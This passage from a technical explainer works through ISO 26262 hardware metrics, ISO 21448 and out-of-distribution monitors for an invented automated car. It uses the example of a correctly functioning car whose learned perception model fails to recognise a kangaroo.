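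In a car with an attentive driver, the system can often respond to a fault by switching itself off. Becker and colleagues note that this may be impossible at Levels 4 and 5. The safe states they suggest for those levels include degraded operation, pulling over and stopping. They accept stopping in the lane as a last resort, even though it would otherwise count as unsafe, because driving on at full speed with a broken system may be worse. In the invented car, a monitor watches the main computer. If it detects a failure, the backup steers the car to the roadside and stops it, which is the car's minimal risk condition.

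The backup has very little time. Suppose the camera can detect an obstacle at 90 metres and the car brakes at 6 m/s². The car needs 64 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so it must start braking within 26 metres, or about 0.9 seconds. If the main computer fails just as the obstacle comes into range, the monitor and the backup must respond within that time. The standard calls the time available before a fault leads to a hazardous event the fault tolerant time interval. Becker and colleagues say it is well under a second for many serious malfunctions.

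The engineers now derive detailed requirements. For example, the hardware must detect a frozen picture within 0.1 seconds, and the software must hand control to the backup within another 0.3 seconds. Under Part 5 of ISO (2018), which covers hardware, the design may include a mechanism that is too slow for the interval, but engineers may not count it in the hardware metrics. A self-test that finds a broken processor after three seconds might help the repair workshop, but it does not count towards the safety goal.

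#### The three hardware measures

The single-point fault metric measures how well the design copes with faults that could violate the safety goal on their own. Engineers add up the failure rates of all the safety-related hardware and find the share that no safety mechanism catches:

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of faults that violate the goal directly) / (total rate of safety-related faults)

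Texas Instruments, which makes automotive chips, describes the single-point fault metric as the percentage coverage for detecting or preventing single-point faults. The part of a fault's failure rate that its safety mechanism misses also counts against the metric. The target is at least 99% for ASIL D, 97% for ASIL C and 90% for ASIL B.

The latent fault metric covers faults that do no harm until a second fault occurs. If the monitor breaks, the car still drives normally, but the next failure of the main computer will go unnoticed. To calculate the metric, engineers take the faults that do not directly violate the safety goal and find the share that does not stay hidden. *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of unofficial notes on the standard, gives the targets as 90% for ASIL D, 80% for C and 60% for B. In an ordinary car, a driver may notice odd behaviour and have the car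 repaired, and ISO's guidelines classify such faults separately as "perceived". A driverless car has to find most of these faults itself.

The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is an absolute rate, while the other two measures are percentages. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) quotes the second edition, which describes it as an "average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime of the item", and notes that reliability engineers had not commonly used such an average. The usual target for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 violations of the safety goal in a billion hours. Instead of calculating this rate, ISO also allows engineers to examine individually each hardware fault that could violate the goal. ISO lists Part 5 as due for revision, so the targets may change.

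For the invented car, assume that the main computer has 1,000 failures per 10⁹ hours, that any of them would stop the car from braking, and that the monitor misses 8 of them. Leaving latent faults aside, the results are:

- Single-point fault metric: 1 − 8/1,000 = 99.2%, against a target of at least 99%.
- PMHF: 8 / 10⁹ hours = 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, against a target below 10⁻⁸.

Latent faults would hardly change this. Suppose the monitor fails 100 times per 10⁹ hours and a test at each start finds 95 of those failures. The latent fault metric is then 1 − 5/1,092, or about 99.5%. Over a life of 10,000 hours, the average rate of computer failures that follow a hidden monitor failure is about 5 × 10⁻⁹ × 992 × 10⁻⁹ × 5,000, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour. That is 0.3% of the rate from the 8 missed failures.

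The computer passes, but it accounts for 8 of the 10 failures that the PMHF target allows. The target applies to the safety goal, so the camera, the wiring, the power supply and the brakes must share the remaining 2. ISO 26262 allows companies to divide the target between suppliers, and a real company would probably ask the computer's supplier for a lower failure rate.

If the rarity of a situation lowers the rating to ASIL B, a single-point fault metric of 90% would allow the monitor to miss 100 of the 1,000 failures instead of 10. The clauses of Part 5 that apply the targets to hardware requirements show ASIL B in parentheses, which means that ISO only recommends the targets at that level.

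#### Checking the design

Engineers calculate the failure rate of the whole system with methods such as fault tree analysis. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published in In Compliance Magazine, describes a tree with the violation of a safety goal at the top and component faults below it, joined by AND and OR operators. Here, an AND would join "the computer freezes" and "the monitor misses it", since the car fails to brake only if both happen.

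Tests on real hardware then show whether the safety mechanisms work. Becker and colleagues suggest injecting faults into their lane-centring system, for example by cutting the control module's power, shorting a lane sensor, exposing it to temperatures above 130°F, or sending steering commands that are too weak, as faulty software might. The car should either stay in its lane or enter a suitable safe state. For the invented car, a tester would freeze the camera's picture at 100 km/h and measure whether the backup takes over within 0.4 seconds.

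Without the monitor, all 1,000 failures would go undetected, and the car would lose its ability to brake for obstacles once in every million hours. The monitor makes this loss 125 times less frequent. The engineers also now know how quickly the backup must respond, which parts use up most of the failure budget, and which tests would prove them wrong. An automated car needs this work more than an ordinary car, whose driver can look out of the windscreen when a camera freezes.

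### A kangaroo stands on the road

The same car, with every part in working order, comes round a bend and a kangaroo is standing in its lane 90 metres ahead. The camera takes a sharp picture, but the computer's learned model, trained on moose, deer and cattle, classifies the kangaroo as part of the scrub behind it and reports a clear road. The car needs to start braking within 0.9 seconds. It does not brake, and it hits the kangaroo at 100 km/h about 2.3 seconds after that deadline.

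Becker and colleagues list parts of a control system that diagnostics should cover, including the processor, memory, program execution, power supply and critical messages. The car's diagnostics might report the following during those three seconds.

| Check | What would set it off | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Frame counter | A frozen or missing picture | A new picture every 0.04 seconds |
| Picture brightness | A blinded or disconnected camera | Normal daylight |
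| Two processors compared | Different answers from the same picture | Both report a clear road |
| Memory checksum | Damage to the stored model | The model is exactly as installed |
| Program timer | A late or missing result | Every result on time |
| Message check | A corrupted message to the brakes | A valid message not to brake |
| Supply voltage | A failing power supply | Normal voltage |

Better diagnostics of this type would not change the result. Becker and colleagues describe low diagnostic coverage of a sensor as detecting values that are out of range or stuck in range. Medium coverage might add constant offsets, and high coverage might add oscillations. The camera's signal has none of these problems. Even if "clear road" counts as a stuck value because it is within range but wrong for the conditions, detecting the error would require information that a kangaroo was there, and the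 car's only source of that information was the computer being checked. Different sensors, or a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, might supply it.

The problem does not show up in the safety documents either. The item definition lists the obstacles that the car must detect, and kangaroos are not among them. In the HARA, the engineers considered what would happen if a braking command failed to arrive when needed, and attributed this to failures of the computer, the wiring and the brakes. The situations they considered may never have included an animal. Becker and colleagues followed industry practice and built 48 driving situations from speed, type of road, the driver's manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. They left out animals, which was reasonable for lane centring because leaving the lane is dangerous whether or not an animal is nearby.

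The safety goal is more awkward because it requires braking for "an obstacle". If the company takes that word literally, it includes a kangaroo, and the company has broken its own goal. The requirements below the goal would still not mention kangaroos, because the engineers derived them from failures of the listed function. If the engineers later noticed the broad wording, they would have to return to the item definition and decide which obstacles the car should detect, and the hardware metrics could not help them choose.

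Each later document meets the requirements of the one above it:

- The functional safety concept requires a stop at the roadside after a failure of the main computer. No failure has occurred, so the backup has correctly done nothing.
- The technical safety concept sets time limits for detecting a failure and handing over control. The car has not exceeded them.
- The hardware still has a single-point fault metric of 99.2% and a PMHF of 8 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, as a kangaroo does not affect the failure rate of a chip.
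- The software detects moose, deer and cattle as well as its specification requires, and it has passed all its tests.

Verification would not expose the gap. ISO 26262 requires engineers to verify that the hardware safety requirements are complete "with respect to the technical safety requirements allocated to the hardware element". This check only finds technical safety requirements that the hardware requirements fail to cover. Fault injection would miss the gap too, because each test begins with a fault. If a tester froze the camera image in front of a real kangaroo, the backup would respond to the frozen image, and the tester would correctly conclude that the safety mechanism worked.

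Becker and colleagues also used systems-theoretic process analysis, which covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts, and found 1,005 possible causes. They classed 27 of these as an incomplete or incorrect process model or calibration, which could in principle include an animal missing from the model. Engineers using this method might well think of kangaroos, but ISO 26262 has no target for how reliably the car should detect them. A separate study sponsored by NHTSA applied the preliminary version of ISO 21448 to lane centring and lane changing at Level 3, to identify triggering events as well as hazards.

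### Comparing the two rates

How often the car would miss an animal depends on two numbers that nobody has measured for it. Assume that it meets a large animal in its path once every 20,000 hours, and that 2% of these animals are of a kind its model does not recognise. The rate of missed animals is then:

(1 / 20,000 hours) × 0.02 = 10⁻⁶ per hour

That rate is 100 times the ASIL D target for random hardware failures and 125 times the invented computer's result, even though no fault has occurred. It also equals the rate at which the computer would fail undetected if it had no monitor.

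Both inputs are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. If half the large animals on the car's roads were kangaroos and the car missed all of them, the rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If both inputs were a tenth of their assumed values, the rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same as the hardware limit. The example shows that a rare animal can matter more than all the hardware failures in a well-designed computer, but not that it does for any car on the road.

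The factor of 100 also does not measure how badly the car fails ISO 26262, because the 10⁻⁸ target is for random hardware faults and the standard has no corresponding target for missed animals. IEC 61508 states its safety integrity levels in probabilistic terms, whereas an ASIL is primarily about avoiding systematic faults, which is the main reason ISO chose a different name. "ASIL D" on a camera computer therefore does not mean that the car will miss fewer than one obstacle in 10⁸ hours. As Koopman and Widen point out, ISO 26262 also does not explicitly require a company to add up the risks from all hazards, so there is no total that would include the risk from missed animals.

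The hardware rate includes any computer failure that could stop the car from braking, whether or not anything is in the way at the time, while the animal rate includes only actual encounters. Some of those animals would jump clear, and some collisions would injure nobody. If the engineers had rated animals separately at E2, the usual hardware target for ASIL B would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the assumed rate of encounters would be only 10 times higher. But that target is looser because the situation is rare, and the encounter rate is lower for the same reason, so this comparison counts rarity twice in the car's favour.

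The evidence behind the rates differs even more. A chip supplier can estimate the failure rate from tests and from large numbers of similar parts in use, and the estimate holds reasonably well in both Sweden and Australia once engineers allow for heat and vibration. The animal rate could differ by a factor of thousands between the two countries, even with the same hardware. To estimate the 2%, the company would also have to know which animals its model misses, and it has no data on animals it has not thought of. ISO 21448 requires a company to set its own criteria for accepting this kind of risk.

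The failures also spread differently through a fleet. Suppose the company sells 100,000 of these cars and each drives for 10,000 hours, or 10⁹ hours in total. The main computers fail about 1,000 times, usually in one car at a time. The monitors detect 992 of these failures, and the backups bring the cars to a stop. On the assumed figures, the fleet also misses about 1,000 animals, and all 100,000 cars share the weakness. Training the model to recognise kangaroos could prevent most of those collisions, but it would not prevent the computer failures. A car with perfect recognition and no monitor would still fail to detect the road ahead as often as the invented car misses an animal.

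## Whether stricter software methods, redundancy and monitors would catch it

A functional safety engineer might reply that the invented company did not apply ISO 26262 strictly enough. Besides hardware metrics, the standard includes Part 6, on software, which lists dozens of methods for specifying, reviewing and testing code. It also recommends parallel channels that can stand in for one another, and checking for wrong outputs while the car is driving. If the company used all of these as strictly as ASIL D requires, one of them might catch the kangaroo.

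### Software methods for a learned model

ISO wrote Part 6 for programs that engineers write line by line or generate from a design. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined how well Part 6 fits a learned model. They counted 75 software techniques, 34 of which are for individual software units, and sorted those 34 by whether they work unchanged, need adapting or do not apply. About 40% of the 34 do not apply. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes is irrelevant to a model made of unnamed numbers.

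The other 20 or so either work unchanged or need adapting. Testing at boundary values carries over because it only concerns inputs and outputs. Fault injection also carries over, since a tester can break links in a neural network or change its numbers at random. A walk-through, in which engineers go through the code together, needs adapting because nobody can read a neural network that way. Many of the techniques the standard highly recommends carry over, but mostly at the lower ASILs.

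A year later, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) went through Part 6 requirement by requirement and counted 83 methods. Both analyses used the 2011 edition. These are the results for some of the main groups.

| Methods in Part 6 | Result for a learned model |
|---|---|
| Coding guidelines (8) | Not directly relevant, though three of them, such as low complexity, could make a model easier to interpret |
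| Design principles for software units (10), such as avoiding recursion | Poor fit, because they assume a conventional programming language |
| Error detection while driving (6) | Range checks and control-flow monitoring work unchanged. Plausibility checks and external monitors work only as far as someone has specified the right behaviour |
| Error handling (4), such as graceful degradation | Usable, though parallel redundancy depends on diverse models or training data |
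| Unit testing (5) | Interface and resource tests work unchanged. Tests against requirements cover only what someone has specified |
| Code coverage (3) | Not directly usable for neural networks, though researchers have proposed substitutes |
| Verification of software units (8), such as inspection and formal proof | Mostly usable in principle, but often dependent on people being able to interpret the model |

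Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain if the software had no specification or people could not interpret it. At each ASIL, they gave a method two points if the standard highly recommends it and one point if it recommends it, then calculated the share of points that remained. Without a specification, 50% of verification and 52% of testing remained, even if people could interpret the software. With a complete specification but software that nobody could interpret, 26% of verification and 97% of testing remained.

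A neural network that detects animals usually lacks both ingredients. The analysis gives no scores for that case, but they cannot exceed 26% for verification and 52% for testing, because removing a second ingredient cannot make a method usable again. The scores rest on two researchers' judgement of which methods apply. They measure how much of the standard a company could still follow, not how many dangerous errors it would find by doing so.

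### Why nobody can completely specify an animal

The missing specification matters most for the kangaroo. Salay and Czarnecki use pedestrians to show why such a specification is hard to write. A standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden. Being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is a necessary condition, which rules out lamp posts but not litter bins. A complete specification would need conditions that include every pedestrian and exclude everything else.

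Adding more conditions does not solve the problem, because they contain words like "leg" and "head", which someone would also have to define in terms of pixels. Animals are even harder to define. "Four legs, a body and a head" describes moose, deer and cattle quite well, but a kangaroo often stands on two legs and an emu has only two.

A training set of labelled pictures is a poor substitute for a specification because it covers only the pictures in it, while a specification applies to every possible input. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the lack of a full specification as a major obstacle to applying ISO 26262 to perception. The standard implicitly assumes that engineers can specify all functionality, so if they cannot fully specify perception, they cannot fully verify it.

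In a code review of the invented car's detector, an engineer compares the software with its specification. The software consists of a training program, which may be correct, and millions of numbers, none of which represents a kangaroo. In requirement tracing, the engineer traces the requirement "detect large animals" to the part of the software that implements it. There the engineer finds a folder of training pictures from Sweden, but the requirement does not specify which pictures the folder should contain.

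Branch coverage measures how many of a program's paths the tests have executed. If a programmer had written a separate branch for each species, the coverage report would show any branch the tests missed. A neural network performs nearly the same additions and multiplications for every picture, so one picture of a moose could exercise almost all of its code. Researchers have proposed instead counting how many of the network's artificial neurons the tests activate. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* that artificial test pictures can raise this count without resembling the unfamiliar inputs a car would meet on the road.

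#### Specifying the data instead

Neither analysis rules out machine learning in cars. Salay and colleagues argue that companies may need it for the functions that nobody can specify. They recommend conventional programming wherever a complete specification is possible, and different safety requirements where it is not. They would have the standard describe software techniques by their purpose, such as making a design clearer, so that it no longer favours particular programming languages. They would also discourage end-to-end learning, in which one model turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it leaves engineers no stable components to check separately.

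Salay and Czarnecki turned these ideas into new requirements, including that the company write the strongest partial specification it can. For example, the detector should still recognize an animal when the picture shifts by one pixel or when snow is added. A tester can check this without defining "animal", and may find that the detector misses a moose in the snow. But the test has to start with a picture of the animal, so it would not reveal a species missing from the collection.

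Their requirements for the training data are more promising. The data must cover the possible inputs adequately, with more examples where the risk is higher. If the company wrote that its pictures must include every large animal found within its ODD, a reviewer could compare them with a list of wildlife in New South Wales and notice within minutes that kangaroos were missing. This may well be the easiest way to find the gap. However, it works because someone has asked which animals live beside the road, and that question comes from the proposed additions to ISO 26262 rather than the standard itself. ISO has since dealt with AI in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

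Stricter software methods would still be worthwhile because they could catch mislabelled training images, or a camera mounted at a different angle in the car than during data collection. But they would probably miss an animal that appears in neither the specification nor the data.

### Two channels with one blind spot

In the edition that Salay and Czarnecki examined, ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for software at ASIL D, and mentions dissimilar software in each path as one way to provide it. The company could therefore install two different animal detectors and have the car brake if either one reports an animal.

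Suppose each detector misses 2% of the large animals it encounters. The probability that both miss the same animal is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

If the misses are independent, the second detector misses 2% of the animals that the first one misses, so both miss 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%, of all animals. If the second detector misses every animal that the first one misses, both miss 2%, and the second detector prevents no collisions. The table also shows the hourly rates, assuming as before that the car encounters a large animal every 20,000 hours.

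| Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | Animals missed by both | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.04% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 25% | 0.5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100% (fully shared) | 2% | 10⁻⁶ |

Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for random hardware faults. A cracked solder joint in one computer usually has no effect on the joints in another, and objects on the road affect neither. However, two detectors trained on the same Swedish pictures are more likely to fail at the same moment when a kangaroo appears. Two cameras behind the same windscreen also face the same low sun. If both channels measure distance from the point where an animal's feet touch the ground, as Volvo's system did, both will get the distance wrong when a kangaroo hops.

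Diversity therefore has to extend to the data. Salay and colleagues suggest using pedestrian detectors with different models and different training sets, and treating any disagreement between them as a warning. One example of redundancy in the 2018 follow-up instead trains different types of model on the same data and lets them vote. Voting can correct errors peculiar to one model, but it helps much less with an animal that is missing from the shared data, although one of the models might recognise the kangaroo by its likeness to a deer.

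The result also depends on how the detectors' outputs are combined. In a majority vote among three detectors, two that were not trained on kangaroos would outvote one that was. If the car brakes whenever any detector reports an animal, the one trained on kangaroos prevents the collision, but the car also brakes for every detector's false alarms. If all three miss the kangaroo, comparing their outputs does not reveal the error.

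Testing each detector separately does not measure how often both miss the same animal. The formula that Werling and colleagues use to estimate a miss rate gives 2% for one miss in 98 encounters. If each detector had that result, the company might multiply the two rates to get 0.04%, but this assumes that their misses are independent. To support 0.04% without that assumption, it would need 2,498 encounters with no animal missed by both detectors. Those encounters would also have to be representative of the animals on the car's roads, including any that the company had not thought of.

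### Detecting an obstacle without identifying it

A second channel is more useful if it does not need to recognise the animal. Salay and Czarnecki consider the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" impossible to specify completely, but they think engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 meters" precisely and implement it with lidar, radar and conventional signal processing. Pedestrians and kangaroos are both obstacles, so a car that detects all obstacles also detects them.

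One version of this design is called a safety envelope. A programmed obstacle detector makes the safety-critical decision, and the learned model may only improve the car's behaviour within the limits set by that decision.

Software can estimate the road surface from a lidar's distance measurements and group the points that rise above it. If a large enough group lies in the car's path, the car brakes. A kangaroo that blends into the scrub behind it still reflects the laser pulses from a shorter distance than the scrub does. A hop would not affect the distance measurement, because the lidar does not infer distance from the position of the kangaroo's feet.

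The requirement still has to define an obstacle, and in practice this largely means choosing a minimum size. Suppose the lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 90 metres, the kangaroo's distance in the earlier example, neighbouring beams are about 31 centimetres apart. Four or five of them would hit an upright kangaroo 1.5 metres tall, but an animal 25 centimetres tall could fit between two beams. If the software ignores anything hit by fewer than two beams, to filter out stray reflections, it is guaranteed to detect only objects taller than about 63 centimetres at that distance.

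#### The cost in false braking

Tall grass, spray from a lorry and a flying plastic bag can also reflect laser pulses. Salay and Czarnecki say the more cautious requirement they propose must still leave the function acceptable to use.

The rarity of unfamiliar animals makes this condition hard to meet. If the lidar channel caused one unnecessary emergency stop every 500 hours, the invented fleet would make 2 million such stops in its 10⁹ hours of driving. If the lidar also detected every animal that the camera misses, it would prevent about 1,000 collisions, or one for every 2,000 unnecessary stops. The lidar would therefore make the fleet more dangerous if more than one in 2,000 of those stops led to an equally serious crash, for example because the driver behind could not react in time.

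Engineers can reduce unnecessary stops by making the car wait until several scans agree. At ten scans a second, waiting for two more after the first takes 0.2 seconds, more than a fifth of the invented car's 0.9-second margin. The car could also brake gently until the evidence improves, but it would need to brake harder later.

Even a perfect obstacle detector would not prevent every collision with an animal. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about an object's existence, its class, and its state, such as its speed. A lidar is good at detecting that an object exists, but planning often requires its class as well. A kangaroo standing beside the lane and a signpost of the same height are both stationary and outside the car's path, but the kangaroo may jump in front of the car. Detecting obstacles without classifying them would therefore probably have prevented the collision with the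 kangaroo standing in the lane, but not necessarily one with a kangaroo that leaps from the roadside.

Adding a lidar goes further than applying ISO 26262 more strictly. Two different camera models could count as dissimilar software even if they were trained on the same images. To see why a lidar would be a better second channel, the company has to ask what a fully working camera system might miss.

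### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The hardware diagnostics in the invented car checked whether the camera and computer were working, whereas an out-of-distribution detector checks whether a picture resembles the training data. It calculates an anomaly score for each picture and rejects those that score above a threshold. ISO 26262 already recommends external monitors for software, so an engineer could reasonably regard the detector as an extension of an existing method.

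The simplest score uses the model's own output. A classifier usually produces a raw score *v* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class *j*) = exp(*v*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*v*ᵢ)

The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest probability. Suppose a model has three classes and a picture gets raw scores of 6, 1 and 0. The largest probability is 0.991, so the anomaly score is 0.009. A second picture gets raw scores of 2, 1.5 and 1, so its largest probability is 0.506 and its anomaly score is 0.494. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor accepts the first picture and rejects the second.

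This works if unfamiliar objects spread the probability across several classes. If the invented model gives "scrub" a raw score of 6 and every other class a much lower score for the kangaroo picture, the monitor accepts the picture. Salay and Czarnecki describe a design in which a simpler, more cautious classifier takes over whenever the main one has low confidence. This design has the same weakness.

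#### Three monitors on small pictures

Henriksson and colleagues compared this simple score with two more elaborate methods, ODIN and OpenMax. ODIN slightly alters each picture in a way that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs more clearly. OpenMax uses statistics from the training set to estimate the probability that a picture belongs to an unknown class. The researchers tested all three methods on four neural networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The unfamiliar inputs were random noise, photographs of house numbers, and pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a more varied collection.

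They then set the threshold so that each monitor rejected 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, and counted how many familiar ones it also rejected. The monitors wrongly rejected 46% to 72% of the familiar pictures when the unfamiliar ones came from Tiny ImageNet, 10% to 67% when they were house numbers, and 0.5% to more than 99% when they were noise. The range for noise was so wide because one network's outputs made noise look more familiar than real pictures.

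The Tiny ImageNet result understates monitor performance, because some of its classes also appear in CIFAR-10 and a monitor cannot be expected to treat those as unfamiliar. None of the pictures were road scenes from a car's camera, so the percentages do not transfer to driving. One combination of network and monitor wrongly rejected 0.5% of familiar pictures when tested against noise but 42% when tested against house numbers, so a good result on one kind of unfamiliar input is weak evidence of how well a monitor will handle another.

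The monitors were also sensitive to small changes during training. A common measure of how well a monitor separates the two groups could vary by as much as 10% for Tiny ImageNet, and 20% for house numbers, between networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A company that retrains its detector on kangaroos should therefore test the monitor again, even if the detector's accuracy has hardly changed.

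#### SMIRK, a pedestrian-braking system with a monitor

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a complete driving function with a monitor and presents a safety case for its machine-learning component. The function, SMIRK, is a Level 1 pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. It is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

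When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, called an autoencoder, compresses that part of the picture to about 3% of its size and then reconstructs it. The developers trained the autoencoder on SMIRK's own training pictures, so it should reconstruct similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and the threshold is 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical error of about 6% of the full range per pixel.

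A score above the threshold stops SMIRK from braking. Borg and colleagues name an animal and a traffic cone as examples of objects that the system should not mistake for a pedestrian. SMIRK can therefore fail to brake for a kangaroo in two ways. The first network may find no pedestrian, in which case the monitor never runs. Or it may mistake the kangaroo for a pedestrian, and the monitor may then correctly reject the picture as unfamiliar. SMIRK also has a final plausibility check, which includes the rule that pedestrians do not fly. A similar rule in an animal detector could reject a kangaroo in mid-hop.

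This was a sensible design for Level 1. According to the project's hazard analysis, a driver could easily compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking but had almost no chance of counteracting unwanted braking. The project also assumed that the car would have a separate function for large animals. A Level 4 car has no driver to compensate for a missed pedestrian, and copying SMIRK's monitor into it would reduce only the risk of unwanted braking.

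For the final tests, the project used pedestrian figures and shapes that it had kept out of training. These are the results.

| Measure | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False positives per picture, within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The monitor brought false positives below the project's limit of 0.1% and rejected every cube and pyramid in the test. About half of the original false positives were distant children whom the network had detected but outlined badly, and braking for them would have been right. The monitor also increased the number of missed pedestrians about 18-fold, although the miss rate stayed within the limit of 7%. The written requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of image sequences, but the results use a limit of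 3%. SMIRK had repeated misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes only under the looser limit.

Over all distances, the monitor added about 2,760 misses, and about 2,550 of them involved men. The only man in the final test data was a road worker, and the training data contained no road workers. His unfamiliar clothing is a plausible explanation, but not a proven one, because two other new figures, a businesswoman and a child, caused far fewer additional misses. Whatever the cause, the monitor rejected many pictures of a person whom the main network had detected correctly.

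In 25 simulated drives towards a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. It never braked for a plain shape. But the simulator contained only what the developers had put into it. They took their list of pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue of figures, in which every child was a boy and every road worker was a man. The project's requirements also covered only upright pedestrians, not people sitting or lying on the road.

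#### What a monitor would do in a driverless car

The invented company could reverse SMIRK's logic so that the car slows down for an unfamiliar object. The company would first have to decide which part of the picture to examine. Borg and colleagues initially gave the autoencoder the whole picture. This looked promising for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but an unfamiliar object hardly changed the score because the background made up most of the picture. They therefore used only the area around a detected pedestrian. If the main network treats a kangaroo as scrub, it marks no area for the monitor to examine. A lidar or radar could supply one, so the monitor would work better alongside a channel that detects obstacles without identifying them.

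False alarms would limit how low the company could set the threshold. The invented camera takes 25 pictures a second, or 90,000 an hour. If the monitor wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, it rejects 90 an hour. Many of these would occur in groups because consecutive pictures are similar, but the car still could not stop each time. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the monitor would miss more kangaroos. Under the earlier assumptions, a monitor that catches 95% of unfamiliar animals lowers the rate of missed animals from 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁸, it would have to catch 99%.

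These experiments from 2022 show how monitors can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often a current one would. Developers can now build monitors on vision-language models, which learn from very large collections of pictures and text that almost certainly include kangaroos. Such a monitor might identify an animal that is missing from the car's own training data. A company can make either the monitor's miss rate or its false-alarm rate look excellent by choosing the threshold for that rate alone, so an assessor should ask for both rates at the same threshold, measured with the company's cameras on the roads where the car will drive.

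A monitor can be useful even when its alarms are too unreliable to control the brakes. Salay and Czarnecki suggest having the car save pictures it classifies with low confidence, so engineers can examine them and improve the training data. This would miss kangaroos that the model classifies as scrub with high confidence. They also cite a proposal to run two autopilots in one car and record where the two disagree. If the lidar detected a solid object where the camera detected only scrub, the car could save the picture without braking, and the company would learn about the kangaroo even if nobody had thought to look for one.

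## Finding functional insufficiencies before release

ISO 26262 starts from the item definition, so the invented company could follow every step without asking whether its list of animals was long enough. Under ISO 21448, it would have to examine that list. Before testing begins, the company specifies the function and its known limits, identifies hazards and evaluates their risk. It then searches for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them, and changes the function to reduce the risk.

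### The steps before testing

The first step needs a more detailed system description than an ISO 26262 item definition, which can leave the choice of sensors open. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies the preliminary version of ISO 21448 to a Level 3 motorway system. It concludes that the analysis requires knowing the sensor types and the algorithms' main functions, because these determine what the system can miss. If a company later chooses a different camera, it may have to repeat the analysis.

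ISO 26262 calls for a functional safety concept, while ISO 21448 leads to functional modifications, which ISO defines as alterations of the functional specification. One example is adding kangaroos to the list of animals. The engineers then update the specification and repeat the steps.

It is less clear how hard a company has to look. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 contains few binding requirements and that most of them are abstract. They found none in the clauses on hazards, insufficiencies or test strategy that requires a company to quantify risk. The search for insufficiencies must be systematic, but it can rest on expert knowledge. A company could comply by having a few experts work through a checklist or by doing a year of fieldwork.

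### From triggering condition to harm

ISO illustrates its cause-and-effect model with an automatic emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes unnecessarily on a highway. The table traces this example to a possible outcome, alongside the kangaroo example. The bend and the car behind are additions to ISO's example.

| Link | Braking for a road sign | Not braking for a kangaroo |
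|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The road bends, so a sign stands straight ahead of the car | A kangaroo stands in front of scrub of the same colour |
| Insufficiency in an element | The classifier sometimes confuses signs with vehicles | The classifier sometimes confuses kangaroos with scrub |
| Output insufficiency | The classifier reports a vehicle | The classifier reports a clear road |
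| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes hard | The car keeps its speed |
| Hazardous event | The car brakes hard with another car close behind | The car keeps its speed with the kangaroo in its lane |
| Harm | The driver behind cannot stop, and the crash injures someone | The crash injures the passengers |

The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, not just the presence of a sign, because the car may pass thousands of signs without braking.

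An output insufficiency is a wrong output from one element, such as the classifier, and the rest of the system may still correct it. ISO calls the weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if the classifier's mistake alone is enough to make the car behave dangerously, and a multiple-point one if another element must also make a mistake. Adding a lidar that detects obstacles without identifying them would change the kangaroo problem from single-point to multiple-point.

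The hazardous behaviour becomes a hazardous event only in a scenario where it can cause harm. Even then, someone may prevent the harm, such as a driver behind who changes lanes.

Some conditions appear at more than one point in the chain. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) sorts them by whether they affect the system's input, the harm, or both. An obstacle's colour can change what a camera system detects but not how dangerous it is to keep driving. Low road friction makes a collision more likely without changing the camera image. The obstacle's presence affects both the input and the harm. Engineers can therefore ignore colour when they estimate severity, but must consider it when they look for causes.

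The model also covers foreseeable misuse. If a Level 2 car steers wrongly while its driver is asleep, ISO typically looks for two insufficiencies, one that caused the bad steering and one that stopped the driver-monitoring camera from detecting that the driver was asleep.

### Risk evaluation without an ASIL

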